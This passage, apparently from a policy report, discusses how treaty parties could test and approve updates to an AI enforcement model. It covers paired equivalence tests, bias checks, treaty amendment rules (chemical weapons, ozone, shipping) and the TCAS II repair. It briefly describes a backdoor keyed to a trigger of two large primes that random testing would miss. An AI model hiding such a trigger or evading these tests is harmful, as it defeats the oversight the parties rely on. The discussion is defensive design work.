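Counting case by case matters because a better average can hide new mistakes. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor gets wrong. In one example, the old model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, that would predict these flips. No sign worked best for every task and every update, so the parties would have to run the cases.

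Using the same cases for both versions also means the test needs far fewer of them. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and a paired comparison removes the variation due to this shared difficulty. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts, uses only the cases on which the versions disagree, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020).

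### How many cases the test needs

Testing only whether the difference between the parties is statistically significant would be a mistake. With 500 cases per party and 4 per cent of verdicts changing, an ordinary significance test would miss a real one-sided shift of 2 percentage points about two times in three, and the engineers could then announce that they had found no bias. Such reasoning is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports, 59 of which claimed that two treatments were equivalent merely because a test had found no significant difference.

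In an equivalence test, the parties first agree on a margin, the largest difference they would tolerate. The update passes only if the evidence shows that the true difference is smaller than this margin. Here they choose 1 percentage point. They accept a 5 per cent risk of passing an update whose true difference equals the margin, and they want a 90 per cent chance of passing one with no true difference.

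Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives an approximate formula for the number of cases per party:

n = 2 × σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

- **σ²** is the variance of the scores, meaning how widely they spread. If 4 per cent of verdicts change, in both directions about equally, then 4 per cent of the scores are +1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The square of +1 or −1 is 1, so the variance is 0.04.
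- **z₁** is 1.645, the number of standard errors that chance exceeds in one direction 5 per cent of the time. It represents the risk of passing a biased update.
- **z₂** represents the 10 per cent risk of rejecting a fair update. Such an update can fail by seeming to favour either party, so each direction gets 5 per cent, and z₂ is 1.645 as well.
- **Δ** is the margin, 0.01.

The result is 2 × 0.04 × 3.29² / 0.0001, or about 8,700 cases per party. If the two versions judged separate random cases instead, and about half of the cases were violations, each version would need roughly 108,000 cases per party.

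The estimate of 8,700 is optimistic, because the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the share of verdicts that change. In Sheng and Lu's main tests, on two sets of programming problems, every new model failed more than 5 per cent of the problems its predecessor had solved. That figure leaves out any problems that only the new model solved. But the models were small, and each update was a whole new release, which is closer to a replacement than to light retraining. If 8 per cent of the enforcer's verdicts changed, the parties would need about 17,300 cases each.

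The parties need even more cases if the cases are related. Twelve months of records from one weather centre provide much less information than one month from each of 12 centres. Miller found that allowing for related questions could make the error bars on a published test three times as wide, so the test would need nine times as many cases for the same precision. The parties could avoid most of this increase by using one month per facility, if they have enough facilities.

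Some verdicts would change without any update, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The parties should run the old version twice on the same cases to see how often its verdicts change. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the answers. In one of his examples, asking twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third.

Errors can also cancel out in the net shift. If the updated enforcer wrongly accused A more often and missed more of A's violations, the +1s and −1s could add up to zero. To guard against this, the parties would test compliant acts and violations separately, with 8,700 of each per party. Real violations are too rare for that, so inspectors would have to stage most of the violations used in the test.

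The choice of margin is political. With 10,000 acts a year, a margin of 1 percentage point could allow 100 more findings against A than against B, which A might consider far too many. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of cases needed, to about 35,000 per party.

### From the first result to the decision

The engineers submit a first candidate. It passes the test on split runs, so the repair works, but it fails the test on the other cases, which number 8,700 per party.

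| Candidate | Party | Changed to "violation" | Changed to "compliant" | Net shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 205 | 143 | +0.71 |
| First | B | 172 | 176 | −0.05 |
| Second | A | 178 | 170 | +0.09 |
| Second | B | 169 | 179 | −0.11 |

The first candidate's net shifts differ by an estimated 0.76 points, which is inside the margin. The 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the results, runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 points. The update fails because part of that range lies beyond the margin. The range also excludes zero, which suggests that the shift against A is real.

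To check whether a country's name is the cause, the engineers swap the parties' names in the case files and run the new version again. Abboud and colleagues used this method on 5,600 pairs of prompts, each describing the same violation of international law with the two countries' roles reversed. All seven models they tested treated rival countries less evenly than fictional countries or countries without a recent conflict. Because any change of wording can alter an answer, the researchers also reworded the opening sentence of some prompts without swapping the roles. On a 15-point scale of unequal treatment, the effect of swapping was 1.24 points larger than the effect of rewording for rival countries and 0.57 points larger for the others.

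Retraining can produce a bias of this kind. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a chatbot. In six of the seven, judgments about disputes between two countries moved in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no significant preference about China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1. Six out of seven could be chance, but a test that also accounted for the size of the shifts was significant. In some models, the language of the question also affected the judgments, so the sealed cases should include records in both parties' languages.

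If the name caused the bias, telling the model to be impartial would probably not remove it. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between national accounts of historical events. GPT-4o-mini preferred the American account to the Chinese one 81 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent of the time when told to be unbiased.

In the invented case, the extra findings stay with the same facilities after the names are swapped, so the names did not cause them. Experts review the changed verdicts and find that many concern university campuses and hospitals with several buildings. The retraining made the model treat any work spread across several meters as suspicious, and A has more such sites than B. A test that only swapped names would have missed this, because the bias depends on A's buildings.

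The engineers add ordinary campuses to the training examples and submit a second candidate. It is tested on a new set of sealed cases because the engineers have now seen the first set. The second candidate's net shifts differ by 0.21 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. It also passes the separate tests on split runs, compliant acts and violations, and the parties accept it.

The parties also need to limit the number of attempts. Each biased candidate has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes in five attempts could reach 23 per cent. If the engineers submit several candidates together, the parties can use the methods in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which extends Miller's approach to more than two models and corrects for the number of comparisons.

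Ten successive updates that each favoured B by 0.9 points could all pass the test, but together they would shift enforcement by 9 points in B's favour. Feng and colleagues call this drift "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They simulated a manufacturer whose software updates each made one of two accuracy measures slightly worse and the other slightly better, alternating between them. When the regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, the software ended up worse on both measures. Comparing each update with every version approved so far kept the drift under control. The treaty parties could do the same by running all the earlier versions on the new sealed cases. Older versions would disagree with the candidate more often, though, so the test would need more cases.

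### What random cases cannot rule out

Suppose the parties also look for one particular fault, such as clearing a training run because its operator calls it medical research, and find no instance in 10,000 random cases. The fault may still exist. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a rule that drug-safety specialists use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If an event does not occur in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 cases, that limit is 0.03 per cent, or about six faults a year among the 20,000 acts that the enforcer judges. The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limit is higher because they contain fewer cases. If only 200 of the cases came from universities, the rate among universities could be as high as 1.5 per cent.

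Testing more cases would lower these limits, and the parties could replay the enforcer's whole archive. *Missing data as data* notes that finding nothing is stronger evidence when a sample covers nearly the whole population. But the archive contains only past acts, and the rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble those tested.

A party that has planted a backdoor can make sure that random tests don't find it. If the trigger is a pair of large primes, a random case will practically never contain it, whether the parties test 10,000 cases or ten million.

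## Changing treaty annexes without ratification: chemical weapons and ozone

Once the tests are finished, the parties still have to decide whether to install the update, and Party A may oppose a sound repair only because the old fault worked in its favour. Treaties on chemicals and shipping have faced a similar problem for decades, because industry changes faster than legislatures ratify amendments. These treaties let states change technical rules without ratification, but they give a state that objects different powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets it force the other parties to decide together. The Montreal Protocol on ozone lets it vote no, but it must comply if it loses. The shipping safety convention SOLAS lets it exempt itself.

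### Two routes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Its annexes contain much of the detail inspectors use, including three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons, and member states have the strictest duties to declare facilities and admit inspectors for these chemicals. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). All its members meet once a year in a Conference, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council.

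*Article XV Amendments*, the part of the Convention on changing its text, makes a true amendment very hard to pass. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff and circulates it. The proposal goes to an Amendment Conference only if a third of the parties say within 30 days that they support considering it. The conference meets at least 60 days after the proposal was circulated. To pass, the amendment needs yes votes from a majority of all the parties and no votes against. Every state that voted yes must then ratify it. Thirty days after the last of them does, the amendment binds all the parties, including any that abstained or stayed away, so a state can stay out of an amendment only by blocking it for everybody.

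The shorter route covers changes to the annexes that concern only administrative or technical matters, and all changes to the schedules. It works as follows:

1. A state sends the proposed text to the Director-General with supporting information, and any other party may add more.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would do to the Convention and sends the evaluation to every party.
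3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council recommends adopting or rejecting it.
4. The parties have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If even one party objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
6. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

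If everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody objects, this takes about a year. An objection has much less effect than a no vote against an amendment, because it only moves the decision to the Conference. Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Conference then seeks consensus for 24 hours and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A state can also object to the Council's rejection of its own proposal and take the proposal to the Conference.

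The same bodies decide whether a change is merely technical. The Council considers the question first, and if a party objects, the Conference settles it when it decides on the proposal. Article XV does not give this decision to a court or a panel of scientists, so two-thirds of the voting states could in principle call a political change technical. The drafters excluded some provisions from the short route, including the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory. Presumably they worried that changes to these inspections, the most intrusive power in the treaty, could be passed as technical.

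### The first change to the list

In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter in the English town of Salisbury. It was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. In late June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same kind of poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers, but Russia denied any part in the attack. Costanzi and Koblentz recount in *Updating the CWC* (2020) that Western governments had known about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations for fear of exposing their sources and advertising a new class of weapon.

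Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Adding Novichoks to Schedule 1 would change what states had to declare and what inspectors checked. This is a fair comparison with an enforcer update, which would also leave the prohibition unchanged and affect how well violations are detected.

On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia responded on 29 November with a five-part proposal. Two parts covered portions of the same families, and a third added one more Novichok. The fourth listed two families of carbamates, nerve agents chemically unrelated to Novichoks that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered another group that some sources had described as Novichoks.

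The Council considered the Western proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2019), Russia's ambassador called it politically motivated but also made chemical arguments. The substance found in Salisbury had a molecular mass of 224 grams per mole, while the proposal's example of the second family had a mass of 657. Shulgin doubted that such a chemical existed or was toxic. He complained that the OPCW's staff had left Russia's extra information out of their evaluation, and he regretted that the OPCW had refused to consider the two proposals together. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), the Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus, and Russia disassociated itself from that consensus.

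Russia lodged its formal objection on 10 April, a few days before the deadline. Its foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", as Sanders-Zakre reported in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*. By then the Council had considered Russia's own proposal and declined to recommend it, because members disagreed about whether its fifth part met the Convention's criteria for Schedule 1. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that an unnamed party objected to that outcome. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference.

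At the end of April Russia suggested merging the two proposals into a compromise text, but the Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. The OPCW's staff had concluded that the fifth part of Russia's proposal did not meet the criteria, and Russia dropped that part in September. On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. This took a few seconds and a single fall of the gavel, according to CBW Events' eyewitness report, *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

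The changes took effect for every party on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), almost 20 months after the first proposal. If nobody had objected, the Western list could have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier.

Russia, the accused state, could delay the decision but not veto it. It failed to merge the proposals or to save the fifth part of its own. Shulgin had also complained about the emphasis on Salisbury in the Council's draft, but OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Conference's decision on the Western proposal, still mentions the attack. Russia could not exempt itself from the result either. But it did add to the strictest list chemicals that an ally of its main accuser had once studied. Parties to an enforcer treaty should expect similar bargains, in which one party agrees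 to fix one fault if another party agrees to fix a different one.

Russia's reasons for joining the consensus are unclear. The other states could have outvoted it, and the threat of a vote was credible because the United States called for one at the same session, on a budget that Russia and China opposed. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that "the only reason consensus works is because there is a threat of a vote". But the states also adopted most of Russia's own proposal. Both the threat and this concession probably influenced Russia, so the case does not show that an accused state will give way whenever the others can outvote it.

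The delay may also have benefited Russia in another way. In April 2018, Russia announced the demolition of a chemical weapons centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichok development began. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules if the demolition was complete by June 2020. Similarly, a party that knew when a stricter AI enforcer would start operating could finish its banned training runs before then. The treaty could prevent this by letting the new enforcer re-examine old records.

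### Ozone: a majority that binds everyone

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gives an objecting state less power. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adopt an adjustment, which changes the controls on substances that the treaty already lists. It may cut how much of a chemical states can produce or consume, or correct the figure for how much damage the chemical does. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try for consensus. As a last resort they can vote, and the adjustment passes if it wins all three of these majorities:

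- two-thirds of the parties present and voting;
- a majority of the voting parties that operate under Article 5, which gives developing countries with low consumption more time to comply;
- a majority of the other voting parties.

An adjustment normally binds every party six months after the depositary announces it, including those that voted against it.

Under the original rule, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, which protected the largest users. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) reports that the parties agreed in London in 1990 to replace this test with the separate majorities, which made it easier to act without some important states. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1999. Through adjustments,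 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Grist reports that the parties voted on nothing until 2016, so they seem to have made these changes by consensus, though they could have called a vote.

Adding a new substance requires an amendment. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), the framework treaty to which the Protocol belongs, sets out the procedure. Two-thirds of the Protocol's parties present and voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the states that ratify it. Unless the Protocol provides otherwise, the amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties have ratified it.

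In 2016, in Kigali, the parties used this route to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. They set a lower threshold of 20 ratifications, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. A state may stay outside, but the amendment, which Britain's FCDO published as *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), bans trade in HFCs with non-parties from 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified by then. A state that ratifies accepts that later majorities can tighten the HFC limits by adjustment, without new approval from its legislature.

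An enforcer treaty could distinguish adjustments from amendments in the same way. Training the enforcer to recognise split runs would be an adjustment, because the treaty already bans those runs. Extending its authority from training to chip exports would need an amendment. The distinction would be harder to apply than in the ozone treaty, where anyone can check whether a chemical is on the list. Retraining might extend the enforcer's reach without anyone having proposed it, as happened in the worked example, when the first candidate began to treat ordinary university campuses as suspicious.

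Under the ozone convention, a new annex that would in effect amend the treaty cannot take effect until the amendment does. The parties to an AI treaty could apply the same rule to any update that widens the enforcer's authority, but they would need tests to detect such updates.

### Ships: silence counts as consent

SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea, counts governments as accepting a change to most of its technical annexes unless they object. None of the six amendments to the previous version between 1966 and 1973 won enough acceptances to take effect, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Under the 1974 text, a change goes ahead unless objections come from more than one-third of member governments, or from governments whose merchant fleets make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage. Governments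 have two years to object, though the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can shorten this to as little as one. Changes now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, and they apply to every member except those that objected.

### Who could block an enforcer update

| Rule | What a change needs | What one unhappy state can do | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, amendment | Yes from a majority of all parties, no votes against, then ratification by those that voted yes | Block it | Every party |
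| Chemical weapons, technical change | No objection within 90 days, or a decision by the Conference | Send it to the Conference | Every party |
| Ozone, adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups of countries | Vote against it | Every party |
| Ozone, new substance | Consensus or two-thirds, then ratification | Refuse to ratify | States that ratify |
| SOLAS, technical annexes | No objection from more than one-third of governments or from those with half the world's tonnage | Exempt itself | Every party except objectors |

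If an enforcer treaty let a single objection stop an update, Party A could block the repair for split training runs indefinitely. It could defend its objection in technical terms, as Russia did, and some of its points might be right.

Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* traces many of the UN climate talks' failures to 1995, when oil-exporting governments blocked the adoption of rules for voting. The talks have run on consensus ever since, so a few states can weaken decisions by threatening to block them. An enforcer treaty should therefore contain its voting rule from the start, because a state that benefits from a veto can use it to block the adoption of a voting rule later.

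Supporters of a veto can reply that it also stops B from installing a biased version, and that states may refuse to join without one. The Convention's short route partly addresses both sides' concerns, because an objection refers the change to all the parties instead of settling the matter. But an objector still gains from the delay. At the rates in the worked example, an eight-month delay would let about 130 more of A's violations escape. The parties could remove most of this incentive by having human inspectors handle the disputed kind of case until the vote.

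Shorter deadlines would also help. With the usual notice periods, an ozone adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to effect, which is a long time for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The chemical weapons and ozone treaties already allow the parties to choose a shorter wait after adoption. But states would need part of the total waiting time to examine a new version of the enforcer, and if it were cut too far, smaller states would have to vote without checking the new version properly.

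Majority rule stops a single state from blocking the correction of a fault, but a coalition could use it to introduce one. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, six votes could be enough to change a method. The ozone treaty's separate majorities are a better model, but they protect groups of states and do little for a single state within a group.

An enforcer treaty might have 20 parties, five of which own most of the world's AI chips. If all 20 vote, an update needs 14 votes, including those of at least three chip owners and eight of the other 15 parties. An update that treated A unfairly could pass with the votes of B, two other chip owners and 11 of the other parties. The original ozone rule would not protect A either. If A owned 30 per cent of the chips and B 40 per cent, B and the remaining states would together hold 70 per cent, well over half.

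One answer to this concern is that the parties will vote on many updates, and a state that loses one vote may win the next. That reassures states whose alliances shift from issue to issue, but does little for a state that faces the same hostile bloc every time. Another answer is to limit what can be decided by majority vote. Vihma, in *Climate of Consensus*, considers majority voting politically unworkable for the climate talks in general but potentially useful on a limited set of issues. For an AI enforcer, repairing proven faults could be one such issue.

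A treaty can limit the majority more directly by requiring evidence. The Montreal Protocol allows adjustments only on the basis of scientific assessments. An enforcer treaty could likewise make a vote valid only if the update had passed the sealed-case test. The main text would have to set the tolerated difference so that the same majority could not raise it. Party A would then have some protection even without a veto, but the requirement would not stop an update containing a backdoor that the test cases failed to trigger.

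If A and B are the only parties, any majority rule gives each of them a veto. They could adapt tacit acceptance so that an update that passes the agreed tests takes effect unless both of them reject it. A could then no longer keep a fault in the enforcer by rejecting the update alone. A and B would have to negotiate the tests instead, but they would do so before either knew which faults would appear, which should make agreement easier.

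An opt-out lets each state refuse an update, so it suits rules that each state applies at home. The ozone convention gives a state six months to declare that it cannot approve a change to an annex. Repeated opt-outs leave countries following different versions of the same treaty. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, describes a case in which Australia had accepted none of 20 newly listed substances, India eight and China 11. Such differences are untidy but workable for ships, because one ship can carry older equipment without changing the rules for other ships.

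Letting parties opt out of updates to an enforcer would defeat the purpose. Party A would opt out of the repair for split runs and stay under the old version while everyone else moved to the new one, so the repair would not reach the states that most needed it. The parties could deter opting out with trade restrictions, as the Kigali Amendment does, by refusing to sell chips to a state that kept the old version. They could also run both versions on every party and act only on violations that both detect. That would hold A and B to the same standard, but the enforcer would still miss every split run that the old version overlooks.

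## Repairing the collision-avoidance system on airliners

Pilots of every nationality must follow the commands of TCAS II, an automated collision-avoidance system, and different versions of it have been in use at the same time for years. In 2000, analysts at EUROCONTROL, Europe's organisation for air traffic management, found a fault in the system. Engineers wrote and tested a repair, and states required it through the annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The worldwide deadline for installing it was in 2017.

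### How two aircraft coordinate

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is the last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. About 30,000 aircraft carry it, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024). Each unit works independently of ground equipment, tracking nearby aircraft through their transponders, which transmit identity and altitude by radio. If another aircraft comes too close, the crew first hears "traffic, traffic". If the risk of collision remains, the unit issues an advisory, a spoken order to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

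Pilots do not always follow the system's advisories, so Version 7.0, which engineers completed in 2000, allowed the two units to reverse their advisories during an encounter. If a pilot told to climb descends instead, the other aircraft can switch from descending to climbing. The designers restricted reversals because pilots would stop trusting a system that kept changing its instructions, and the fault was in those restrictions.

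*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) describes two of the software's flaws. The software assumed that the pilot was obeying its advisory when it predicted the aircraft's path. It therefore kept a "climb" advisory that would have worked if followed, even while the aircraft was descending. It also blocked reversals while the two aircraft were at almost the same altitude (within 100 feet, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1*, 2012).

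Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same altitude, and a controller tells one pilot to descend just before TCAS issues that pilot an instruction to climb. The pilot follows the controller, while the other pilot follows a TCAS instruction to descend. Both aircraft descend, staying within 100 feet of each other in height, and TCAS never issues the reversal that would separate them.

### Yaizu and Überlingen

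This happened off the Japanese city of Yaizu on 31 January 2001. A controller mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend towards a DC-10. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reported in 2002 that the 747's captain kept descending after TCAS ordered a climb. He had already started down, could see the other aircraft and doubted that his own could climb well at that height. The DC-10's crew obeyed a TCAS order to descend. Last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 of the 427 people on the 747.

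On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying passengers to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

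Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, identified two immediate causes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004): the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against the advisory. It also found underlying failures of management and regulation. The controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and, for some minutes, his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. International rules did not make it clear enough that a TCAS advisory overrides a controller, and the Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority.

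The investigators found no malfunction in TCAS. If both crews had followed their first advisories, the aircraft would have passed safely. EUROCONTROL also simulated the collision with a repair its analysts had drafted in 2000. This time TCAS reversed the advisories, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new one. The crew had obeyed the earlier advisories, so the repair would probably have prevented the collision. Chabert (2004) concluded in *SIR Final Report* that TCAS had met its specification but the reversal logic had failed to achieve its purpose. An AI enforcer could fail in the same way if its designers assumed, for example, that every facility reports its electricity use honestly. Testing the enforcer against its specification would not reveal the problem, because the specification would contain the same assumption.

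### What version 7.1 changed

The new reversal logic checks whether the aircraft is moving in the direction that TCAS ordered. If it is not, the software predicts the aircraft's path from its observed vertical speed instead of the ordered maneuver. The revision also relaxes the rule that blocked reversals between aircraft at nearly the same altitude.

The other main change replaced one spoken order. Version 6.04a, the predecessor of 7.0, had told pilots to "reduce climb" or "reduce descent", but some heard only "climb" or "descend" and climbed or descended faster. Version 7.0 replaced these phrases with "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not specify a direction. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports that crews reacted the wrong way to almost 5 per cent of these advisories when they came first in an encounter. In 2003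 the crew of an Airbus over France, told to slow their climb, nearly doubled it and passed within 300 feet vertically of another Airbus. Version 7.1 uses "level off, level off" instead, correcting an earlier repair whose weakness became clear only when crews used it in flight.

### The same encounters under old and new logic

Chabert found that EUROCONTROL's first draft of the reversal repair could help in only half of the encounters between two aircraft with TCAS. To prevent conflicting orders, only the unit whose transponder has the lower identification number may start a reversal. If the disobedient pilot was in the other aircraft, the draft changed nothing. Countries receive these numbers in blocks, so the repair's success would have depended partly on where the aircraft were registered. This dependence favours no country in aviation, because a collision destroys both aircraft. In an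 AI enforcer, a tie-breaking rule chosen just as innocently could shift enforcement in one party's favour.

The first draft also made matters worse in one type of simulated encounter. Chabert's team revised it and tested the new version on those encounters, on radar data from four real events including Überlingen, and on more than 1,000 ordinary encounters recorded over Europe. The revision fixed the problem, and the team found no side effects.

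American and European organisations then tested it independently. Zeitlin and colleagues report five evaluations, some with more than a million simulated encounters per run. The testers counted near collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. About one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The testers then calculated a risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it.

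When one pilot ignored the advisory, the new logic cut the risk ratio from 9.7 to 8.1 per cent in a model of American airspace and from 23.1 to 20.2 per cent in a European one. In a standard model from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, the ratio fell from 42.2 to 32.0 per cent. It hardly changed when both pilots obeyed. These models contain few of the encounters the repair was meant for. In simulations built around such encounters, the new logic reduced near collisions by 46 per cent. The testers also ran old and new versions together and found no compatibility problems.

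The researchers also compared the outcomes encounter by encounter, as the treaty parties compared verdicts in the worked example. They estimated how often the new logic would prevent a near collision that the old logic allowed, and how often the reverse would happen. Keeping the old version was about seven times as risky as upgrading, but the upgrade did cause some near collisions, although Chabert's tests had found none. The new logic would have been slightly worse than the old if every pilot had obeyed promptly, and it was safer only when compliance fell below about 99 per cent. Radar records from Boston showed that most pilots there had not responded promptly and correctly, so the new logic was the safer choice.

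Whether to update an enforcer can likewise depend on how states behave. Retraining it to recognise split training runs helps if Party A splits its runs. If no party does, retraining can only add false accusations, such as those against ordinary university campuses in the worked example. The parties therefore need to know what states are doing as well as how the old and new versions compare.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generated 5 million encounters for stress tests, with manoeuvres timed to cause TCAS the most trouble. The old and new logic behaved differently in several thousand of them. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory looked for a pattern in the resulting near collisions that would reveal a weakness and found none.

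Reviewers also read the proposed code line by line and caught a few significant errors. They traced every route by which the change could affect the rest of the program and confirmed that it acted only through the reversal logic. Nobody can currently trace the effects of retraining a language model this completely.

Even in aviation this check is becoming harder. In ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, a computer rather than engineers works out the rules for choosing an advisory. Engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and assign penalties to collisions, needless alerts and reversals. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stores the results in a large table. To correct a fault, engineers can change a penalty and recompute the table, but this may alter advisories in situations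 unrelated to the fault. The process resembles retraining, except that engineers can still look up the advisory for any situation.

### From a standard to every cockpit

RTCA, the American body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, began work on the repair in 2004. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, joined at the end of 2006. By July 2008 the two had completed a joint standard for version 7.1, though such standards are not binding until regulators require them.

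The Chicago Convention lets ICAO set such requirements worldwide without ratification. Under Article 90, two-thirds of the ICAO Council, which had 36 member states at the time, can adopt a change to an annex. The change takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all parties to the convention register disapproval. Under Article 38, a state that will not follow an international standard must notify ICAO, which then informs the other states. If the standard has changed, the state has 60 days from the change's adoption to give notice. This process, called filing a difference, resembles the opt-out in the shipping convention, but a state may file a difference long after the change has taken effect.

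When a state files a difference, other states can still refuse to admit its aircraft. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights in 2002, but the Tupolev had to carry it to enter European airspace. The European Union used the same power to require version 7.1 on aircraft operating in European airspace. EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012) gives the EU regulation's deadlines as March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for existing ones. Annex 10 of the Convention, which covers aviation communications and surveillance, set later deadlines of 2014 and 2017.

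| Date | Event | Years since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 | Analysts identify the reversal fault | 0 |
| January 2001 | Near miss off Yaizu | 1 |
| July 2002 | Collision at Überlingen | 2.5 |
| July 2004 | Revised repair ready for wider review | 4.5 |
| July 2008 | Joint standard complete | 8.5 |
| December 2011 | EU publishes its deadlines | 12 |
| December 2015 | EU deadline for existing aircraft | 16 |
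| 2017 | Annex 10 deadline for existing units | 17 |

Chabert and Drévillon had warned against such a slow schedule. They estimated that the two faults together would cause one collision every three years in Europe, and that version 7.1 would reduce this to one every 12 years. The latest date they considered for completing the upgrade was the end of 2013, two years before the EU's deadline. Their estimate was rough, because the figure for the reversal fault, which made up most of the risk, rested on two incidents at one airline. The highest plausible rate of such incidents was 30 times the lowest.

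ICAO changed the instructions to pilots much sooner. According to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, the Japanese and German investigators had both asked it to make clear that TCAS takes precedence over controllers, and it amended its rules in November 2003, 16 months after Überlingen. The new wording did not solve the problem by itself. In 2008 Chabert and Drévillon still assumed, from European flight data, that pilots ignored one advisory in five.

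An AI enforcer running in a single data centre would avoid the years that airlines needed to refit their fleets. But developing the repair, testing it and agreeing on a standard took the first eight and a half years, which faster installation would not have shortened. At the pace Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect, AI would go through at least four development cycles in that time.

### A fault that no state wanted to keep

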